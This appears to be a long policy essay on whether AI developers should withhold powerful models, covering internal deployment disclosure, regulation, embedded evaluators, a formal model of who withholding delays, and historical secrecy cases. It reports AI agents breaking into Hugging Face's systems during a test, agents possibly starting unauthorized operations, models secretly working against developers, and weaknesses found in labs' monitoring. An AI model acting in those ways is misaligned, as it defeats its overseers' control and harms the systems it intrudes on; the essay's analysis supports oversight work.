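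Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models that could substantially speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend, for example on the company or on whether a government stepped in. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research abilities for their own use. Someone can expect this practice to grow without expecting every company to adopt it, which may explain the gap.

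Twelve interviewees mentioned the advantage a company would lose by letting competitors use the model, and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. One of them estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computing time to customers would be a waste. But ten interviewees cited the need for revenue as a reason to release the model. A startup founder said that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see growing sales.

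Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some invitees through papers on self-improving AI and others through personal recommendations, which probably favoured people who already took the subject seriously. They also had Claude sort the answers into categories. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The reasons are more useful, because several of the people who gave them worked at the companies in question.

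The interviewees disagreed about whether governments should set fixed limits on AI research by AI, but almost all favoured some form of transparency. One preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to fixed limits, because people could then make informed decisions as the technology developed.

### What a developer should disclose

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to say what such reports should contain. They count a model as internally deployed if it does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible, because a publicly available model can corrupt its successor's training data just as an unreleased one can.

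The paper proposes questions about four subjects: what the model can do, what the company uses it for, what safeguards surround it, and who controls it. The authors would start with these, which they think would be the least costly to answer:

- How do the abilities of the internal models differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- Which kinds of bad behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
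- How much of the work that models do on the company's training systems does a human expert review, and how?

Answering the question about abilities honestly would reveal the hidden model in the earlier example. Charnock and colleagues want the company to report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of its models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outsiders would get the details in confidence. Anthropic has already published some information of this kind about Mythos Preview. It reported that the model made its staff four times as productive on average, and that the company spent 24 hours testing the model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely.

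The paper acknowledges that disclosure carries risks. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors may do the same. A detailed description of its monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model evade it. Companies might also look less closely at their own practices so that they have nothing embarrassing to report. Confidential reports would reduce the danger from rivals and attackers, but they would not give companies a reason to look for their own failures.

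Outsiders also can't easily check whether a report is true. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only a weak incentive to mislead, because a written record could count against them later. That seems optimistic when nobody outside the company could discover the most important fact. Inspection provides better evidence than a report. In one case the paper describes, a researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR reported similar findings about OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026, after three weeks of tests with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

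### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is one of three sets of rules that already cover some of this. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models. They must also send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

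New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries and a framework that covers internal use. Some provisions of both states' laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories report how they have used a model and how they expect to use it, including in developing and testing other models. They also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

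Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models a developer must disclose or make public. The company with the hidden model would have to tell California something about the risks of using it, but might have to say very little if it judged those risks to be low. It could probably obey the law without telling the public that the model exists. These rules therefore fall well short of Kokotajlo's proposals. They come closer to Gutmann and Thompson's rule, since legislators debated them openly, but the public can't judge whether a company's reasons for secrecy are good if it doesn't know what the company is hiding.

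### Who should decide

Even if everyone had the facts, somebody would still have to decide whether to release a model. The company that built it knows most about it and can act fastest. Anthropic decided internally to restrict Mythos Preview before any regulator could have examined the model properly. But a company makes or loses money from its decision, and the people it endangers can't vote its executives out. According to the essay on Schneier's blog, whether to release such a model is "not a choice a for-profit corporation should be allowed to make".

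A regulator can order a company to act against its wishes and, in a democracy, ultimately answers to voters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a regulator with real power, although his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard for their slowness. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he proposes mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as aviation officials can ground an aircraft.

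The strongest objection to a regulator is that a government may want the model for itself, as the White House reportedly did with Mythos Preview. Inspection before release would also miss a model that its developer never intends to release, so the regulator would need authority over internal use. Otherwise officials could act only after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the best known, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

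Outside evaluators have expertise that most regulators lack, and they can disagree with a company in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give the public a comparison that no single company could have provided. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

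But evaluators can't stop a release, and they depend on companies for access. Their methods are also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to get test results that reveal much about how a model will behave in other settings. An evaluator who had to approve every release would be making a political decision about acceptable risk from weak evidence, so evaluators are better suited to advising whoever decides.

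An international body could bind developers in several countries at once, which no national regulator can do, and it could give people outside the United States a say. Kokotajlo thinks a serious slowdown would need this kind of cooperation. The main doubt is whether countries would agree to it and obey it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, and more so about international restraint, though it says political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected that getting developers to prove their compliance would be "a nightmare". A body strong enough to enforce its decisions everywhere would itself be very powerful, and voters would have even less control over it than over their own government.

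A national regulator that has authority over internal models and pays its own evaluators looks like the most workable of these options for now. It would not solve the problem of foreign developers, and the American government showed no sign of creating one in 2026.

### The embedded evaluators

Companies have instead begun to give access to outsiders they choose. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with the same sort of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside assessment of their safety practices.

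Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. That joint group conflicts with an earlier open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

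By mid-October Anthropic had also admitted six researchers from METR, whose position is stronger. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish, though it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say that it has removed something and whether it agrees with the reason. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Unlike bank examiners,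 METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could presumably ask it to leave.

OpenAI's start was rougher. In October it dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still committed to embedding assessors.

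On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will examine one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging, and none of them has the job of checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

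These are pilots, and OpenAI has said it wants longer engagements later. But even when an assessor sees an unreleased model, the public may learn nothing about it. Transluce has six weeks to study how OpenAI tests the behaviour of its models, including some unreleased ones, and it may not publish its results on any model that OpenAI uses only internally.

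## Whether withholding delays the people it is meant to stop

A company or regulator deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know whom that would delay. A developer who restricts a model capable of hacking hopes to delay criminals and hostile governments while defenders repair their software. The restriction achieves little if criminals find an equally good tool within weeks, and it does harm if the hospitals they attack are left without one to defend themselves.

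This comparison rests on the idea of marginal risk, which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the risk of releasing a model is only what it adds to the harm people could already do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang has a 20% chance of breaking into a hospital with its existing tools and a 25% chance with a new model. The marginal risk is five percentage points, even though a test of the model alone would give 25%.

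Assessing releases by marginal risk can mislead when developers do it one after another. Once a model is public, it counts among the tools people already have, so the next developer can also call its own addition small. Six releases that each add five percentage points take the gang from 20% to 50%, although no single release looked reckless. As with the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious developer can set the standard for the rest.

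### Commey's model

Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the comparison separately for three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may try to get around withholding by stealing the model, training their own model on its answers, buying access through a middleman or using a foreign rival's model. Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill and mostly use whatever is public. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and individuals who maintain and protect software.

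In the model, a developer already has a dangerous but useful AI and chooses one of four policies. The developer can keep the AI on its own servers for approved users, or give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights. It can also publish the weights at once, either with safeguards that skilled users can remove or with almost no safeguards.

Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ, while the restriction lasts. The average wait is 1/λ years. For illustration, he sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group finds a substitute within a year is 1 − e^(−λ), or 61% for these attackers and 50% for the defenders.

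So under these assumptions the restriction leaves attackers ahead. To prove the general result, Commey adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability, counting later years less at a discount rate ρ. The total is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)),

which rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If the developer released the model to everyone at once, and everyone could use it immediately, that advantage would disappear. After a year, release would have added 39 percentage points to the attackers' chance of having the capability and 50 points to the defenders'.

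This calculation, which seems to favor release, leaves out the opportunistic attackers. They would probably still have no substitute after a year, so release would take them from almost no access to full access, a bigger gain than either of the other groups gets. The calculation also ignores how much each group can do with the model. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, and release still helps attackers more. The calculation also doesn't count the harm from weights that nobody can recall. When opportunistic misuse is severe enough, restriction is the better policy no matter how quickly the sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

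Withholding a model from the public takes nothing away from a government that already has an equivalent one, and it may deprive the people that government targets of a useful tool. The developer can therefore justify withholding the model only on the grounds that it stops other people.

### The chance that a head start works

Selected defenders gain nothing from early access until they have repaired something. In Commey's model, a defender-first window works only if they finish before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Let μ be the rate at which defenders get protection in place, λ the attackers' rate and τ the length of the window in years. The probability that the defenders finish in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is μe^(−μ*t*) d*t*, and the probability that the attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−λ*t*).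 Multiplying these and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end gives

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no deadline. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's illustrative values are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, so defenders need about five months on average to make repairs and attackers need about 13 months. A three-month window then works about 42% of the time, and a one-year window about 70%. Even an endless window would work only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes finish first. If defenders instead need two years on average and attackers only three months (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), a one-year window works 11% of the time, and making it longer barely helps.

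Very short head starts usually fail, even at the more favourable rates. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave selected security partners access to its new model GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). With μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a two-week head start works about 9% of the time. Z.ai also used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, so the delay may have been useful in other ways. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the lasting registration requirements OpenAI and Anthropic place on their best models for hacking.

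In the formula, all defenders finish at the same time. But a bank may install a repair within days and a clinic within a year, so a window long enough for the bank can be too short for the clinic. The formula also leaves out faulty repairs and approved users who leak the model.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey then combined the benefits and harms of each policy into a single score and found the best policy for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. He repeated this with wider ranges for the inputs.

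| Policy | Share of combinations it wins, main ranges | Share it wins, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions, at once | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access comes out best in only 7.7% of cases and minimal restrictions in 0.5%. An analyst can therefore make controlled access look like it is rarely the best option or nearly tied for first by choosing the ranges. The shares also aren't probabilities, because nobody knows which combination of inputs resembles the real world.

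How often controlled access wins depends more on how many amateurs a release would equip than on how quickly a foreign intelligence service catches up, although public debate often concentrates on the intelligence service. Controlled access wins 38.2% of the combinations with the most opportunistic misuse and 2.5% of those with the least. Its share varies less with how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, falling from 25.3% of the combinations in which they are slowest to 12.9% of those in which they are fastest.

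Commey's paper is a single-author preprint, and he assumed the inputs instead of estimating them. He calls the formulas elementary and thinks they are useful for showing which quantity each argument about delay relies on. The model also excludes events that help attackers and defenders at the same time. That is a serious gap, because the most visible kind of substitute in 2026 was a rival's open-weight model, which anyone could download on the same day.

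### How far open models lag

Outsiders can measure how far open models are behind the frontier, though not how quickly a spy agency steals a model or trains its own. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On AISI's simulated company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it comes from fewer tests.

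The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Safeguards hardly interfered, and when V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, AISI overcame the refusals by trying again.

An estimate from October puts the gap near the top of AISI's range. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model for hacking was then GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In May Epoch AI had found a gap of only four months in general ability, so open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking when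 it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that when CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

Z.ai's own figures are more favorable to GLM-5.3. They show it scoring 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits. This fits the earlier evidence that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploits, and suggests that a restriction delays attackers longer in building exploits than in finding flaws.

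By a rough calculation, people who depend on open models might have to wait until May or June 2027, 13 or 14 months after Mythos Preview was announced, for one that matches its hacking ability. This assumes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated, and that open models follow the same trend six to seven months behind. The uncertainty about Mythos Preview's lead widens the range to between nine and 20 months, and even nine months is longer than many sceptics expected. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

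Some attackers would not have had to wait so long. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on one of AISI's simulated networks, and a skilled attacker might get past a hosted model's safeguards or buy someone else's access. The calculation therefore applies best to people who can't bypass safeguards or buy access.

People may also not be able to use a model's weights as soon as the developer publishes them. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, but it recommends running them on at least 64 specialised chips. A well-funded criminal group could rent those chips more easily than a small hospital could. But a legitimate security team can apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a restricted model, while a criminal would have to lie in the application. Nobody has measured whether defenders or sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster.

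Restrictions on AI models can get in a defender's way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records from any outside AI company. The case shows that defenders can have an account with a leading AI company and still be unable to use its model when they need it. Commey notes that nobody compared the tools under controlled conditions, so the case can't show how often safeguards block legitimate work.

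### Aisle's tests of cheaper models

Some critics thought attackers already had substitutes for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. Their main evidence came from Aisle, a company that finds and repairs software flaws with AI. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he gave smaller, cheaper models the relevant code for several flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that gives an attacker full control of a machine.

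The eight models' results differed widely on a subtler flaw, which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Only one model recovered the whole chain of reasoning behind it, and another described the code as robust.

Aisle had already done much of the searching before it gave the models the code. It isolated the faulty function and told them where the function's input came from, while someone looking for a new flaw starts with a program that may have hundreds of thousands of files. Asking the models to look for security flaws may also have encouraged them to report one. After a reader raised this problem, Aisle gave the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. In its results for six models, each tested three times, 12 of the 18 attempts still reported a flaw, and only one model was right every time.

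False alarms matter more in a full search because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 sound functions and ten flawed ones. A model that flags all ten flawed functions and 5% of the sound ones produces 510 reports, and somebody has to work out which 500 are false alarms.

Aisle also didn't ask any of the models to produce a working exploit. The models discussed how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and most of their reasoning was sound. But the attack was too large to fit into one request, and none proposed Mythos Preview's solution of splitting it across 15 requests. Several suggested other solutions, which Aisle did not test.

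Fort admits that his tests don't show that a cheap model could find and exploit such a flaw by itself. He argues that the real advantage is the system around the model, which chooses the code to examine and filters out mistakes. Aisle builds such systems and so has an interest in this conclusion, though its record of finding flaws in widely used software gives the argument some support. Schneier on Security cited the tests as a reason to doubt how much of an advance Mythos Preview was. The Decoder concluded more carefully that the tests cast doubt on whether Mythos Preview's abilities are exclusive to it, but not on its overall performance.

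The tests concern what Commey calls sophisticated attackers. A skilled team could probably have built a system like Aisle's with public models in April 2026 and found many of the same flaws. An amateur could not have done this with public models, but Anthropic engineers with no security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. The restriction therefore probably delayed amateurs much more than experts, at least in finding flaws. A supporter can still call that a success, because there are far more amateurs than experts.

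### How fast the repairs came

Project Glasswing gave defenders time, but the repairs came slowly. By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, or about 6%. These are the company's own figures, which Alan Coopersmith (2026) relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The total before checking and reporting was much larger, with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counting over 10,000 serious flaws found in the project's first month.

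In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, looked again at Project Glasswing when it was almost five months old. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings and had entered 2,736 of them in its public ledger. The ledger listed 202 as repaired and 2,096 as reported to the software's maintainers but not yet confirmed as repaired. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 repairs, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* had already complained in response to the May report that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for anyone to check its data.

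Progress depended on how fast people could check the models' findings and fix the flaws. Anthropic says its human review of each finding limits how many it can report. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks found that about 30% of the reports it got from Mythos Preview and two other models were false alarms, although the rate fell as it gave the models more information about its products. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

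The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. Among findings for which the ledger gives both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings than repaired ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because withdrawn and duplicate entries make up 9% of the ledger, about the share expected if Anthropic's claim is right, and most entries have no verdict yet.

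These figures allow a rough estimate of μ for open-source software. Leaving out withdrawn and duplicate findings, maintainers had received about 2,300 reports and repaired 202, or 9%, in almost five months. If Anthropic had reported every flaw on the first day, that would imply a constant rate of about 0.22 a year. With λ = 0.95, even an endless window would work for only 19% of the flaws, well below the 72% that Commey's assumed rate gives. The dashboard's count of 421 repairs would raise the figure to 34%. The true repair rate is higher than these estimates because Anthropic reported many of the flaws later. But both counts are of repairs that programmers have written, and users still have to install them.

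Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was much faster. It fixed 423 security bugs in April after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's developers credit both better models and their own improved methods for directing them and filtering the results. Anthropic's dashboard showed only 97 repairs in late May, far fewer than Mozilla made in April alone, so it probably leaves out many of the repairs partners made themselves.

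A team that took a month on average to protect its users (μ = 12) would finish before the attackers in Commey's model 93% of the time. The same head start can therefore be very valuable to Mozilla but nearly worthless to a project with one overworked maintainer.

Even Mozilla's users are exposed between the day it publishes a fix and the day they receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases before users got the updates. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Restricting Mythos Preview no longer protected anyone from this kind of attack, because an open model could already build the exploits.

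Anthropic follows the software industry's usual rule of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first. The 45 days give users time to install the patch, but Epoch AI's result suggests that attackers can now use some of that time too. Similarly, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

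Which defenders get access also matters. Schneier on Security argues that Mythos Preview probably works best on widely used software, which resembles its training data, and that Anthropic's first partners were the companies that make such software. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems are less like that data. An attacker who knows one of these fields well could supply the expertise the model lacks. The specialists who might have protected these systems had no access, so μ for those systems was close to zero however long the window lasted.

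### What a developer would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. A developer deciding whether to withhold a particular model could try to estimate each of them:

- How long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route. Regular tests of open and rival models give an upper limit, since theft or private development may be quicker. The tests should cover finding flaws and exploiting them separately.
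- How long various defenders need to get a substitute they may legally use, and what it costs them. A survey of hospitals, small firms and open-source maintainers would reveal more than a list of the companies already admitted.
- How long it takes a defender with access to put working protection in place. The developer would have to follow each flaw from the first report to the installed update, and publish the results for different kinds of organisation.
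- How many attackers only a public release would equip, and how much harm they would do. This is the hardest to estimate in advance. Tests with amateurs would show what they can achieve with the model and with the tools they already have.
- How much extra protection wider access would produce. The developer could admit a random selection of qualified applicants and compare their repair rates with those of applicants still waiting.
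- How often a hosted model refuses legitimate security work, and how long a defender then waits for an exception. Companies could get this from their own records, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that it is worth knowing before an emergency.

The first and third estimates would show whether a defender-first window could realistically work. If attackers will have a substitute in three months and most repairs take a year, a longer window won't help much, and the developer would do better to pay for more maintainers. The fourth estimate could still justify keeping the model from the public, but the developer should then say that the aim is to protect people from amateurs.

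Commey also proposes that developers name in advance the events that would make them reconsider the decision, such as a new foreign model, a sharp fall in prices or a failure to deliver the promised repairs. By that standard, Anthropic should have reviewed its restriction on Mythos Preview when GLM-5.3's weights became public.

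## Whether secrets last and a model kept inside is contained

GLM-5.3 gave attackers a substitute for some of Mythos Preview's abilities without anyone taking anything from Anthropic. Withholding can also fail at the developer itself. Someone may steal the capability, as von Zahnd does with the manuscripts in *The Physicists*, or talk about it, or the model may do damage while only its developer is using it. We can learn something from history about leaks and theft, but less about the last danger, because older secrets could not act by themselves.

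### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium atoms had split, and by February 1939 any physicist could read about it. It was too late to hide fission, but Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, hoped to hide how many neutrons each splitting atom releases. If those neutrons split more than one other atom on average, the reaction multiplies, and a bomb might be possible. Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933 and had assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

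On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, and suggested that physicists might agree not to publish. Some colleagues in America held back their papers, but Joliot-Curie's team published its first result in March. When the Americans appealed again, the team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already heard of similar work. On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about the military possibilities. One laboratory's refusal was enough to end the agreement, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse.

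Physicists found silence easier to accept once the war started. In October 1939 Joliot-Curie's own team deposited a sealed envelope containing a paper on chain reactions at the French Academy of Sciences. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to delay anything of military value. The authors could have refused, but most agreed. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so nobody lost credit for a discovery by waiting.

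This censorship had some success against Germany. Enrico Fermi and Szilard found in 1940 that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so suits a reactor, and Szilard insisted that the measurement stay unpublished. The German physicist Walther Bothe got a discouraging result for graphite in 1941, probably because his sample was impure, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered. German physicists interned in England were astonished when they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, according to recordings from hidden microphones.

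The Soviet Union found out much earlier. At the start of 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. He noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Soviet intelligence already had better evidence, because its agents had obtained British plans the previous autumn. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, later passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

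Flerov's inference is a problem for anyone who wants to hide that a capability exists. The censors had kept every technical detail out of the journals, and he learned what he most wanted to know from the gap they left. An AI company would risk the same kind of exposure if its best researchers all stopped publishing on one subject.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering it safely was expensive. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they could do without one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anybody can use the published number to encode a message, but decoding it requires the two primes. Multiplying 61 by 53 is quick, but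 working out which primes produced 3,233 takes longer, and with primes of a hundred digits or more it was beyond the computers of the day. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

GCHQ classified all three results and made little use of them. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a method very close to Cocks's. An employee of the US National Security Agency, writing as a private citizen, warned that publishing such work might break export law, but the academics went ahead. GCHQ acknowledged its own discoveries only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

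As far as anyone knows, nobody leaked or stole GCHQ's work, yet secrecy kept the method from the public for only three or four years. For the next twenty years, GCHQ hid little more than the fact that it had discovered the method first. Perfect security inside an organisation does not slow down competent outsiders working on the same problem.

### The H5N1 papers, 2011 to 2012

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The teams submitted papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

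In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Public health researchers with a good reason could have the full papers. This resembles gated access, and it failed largely because nobody had a way to run it. Someone would have had to decide which researchers in dozens of countries qualified, and stop them from passing the papers on. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

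The board looked at revised versions in March. Fouchier had made clear that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, and officials argued that the details would help countries recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared by the end of June.

The six board members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper may have been right. No attack or accident is known to have followed from it, but publishing it could still have been reckless. An AI company has one advantage over the board, because users of a hosted model never get a copy of it, while a researcher who has read a method can repeat it to anyone.

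### The secrets nobody can count

| Case | What people hid | From whom | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Measurements, then a whole weapons project | Germany, the Soviet Union and the public | About five years from the public; under two from Soviet intelligence | Spies obtained the plans, and the United States used the bomb |
| Public-key encryption | A mathematical method, and who found it first | Everyone outside a few agencies | Three or four years for the method; over twenty for GCHQ's role | Academics found the method independently, and GCHQ later confessed |
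| H5N1 | Details of two experiments whose results were public | Everyone except approved researchers | About six months | The board changed its mind |

All three cases are on the list because the secrets came out, so we can't conclude from them that secrets never last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency made 20 secret discoveries in the 1970s and that 15 are still secret today. A historian can study only the five that were disclosed, so a failure rate of 25% looks like 100%. This is a form of survivorship bias. Anyone drawing up the table in 1996 would have left out GCHQ because its work was still secret.

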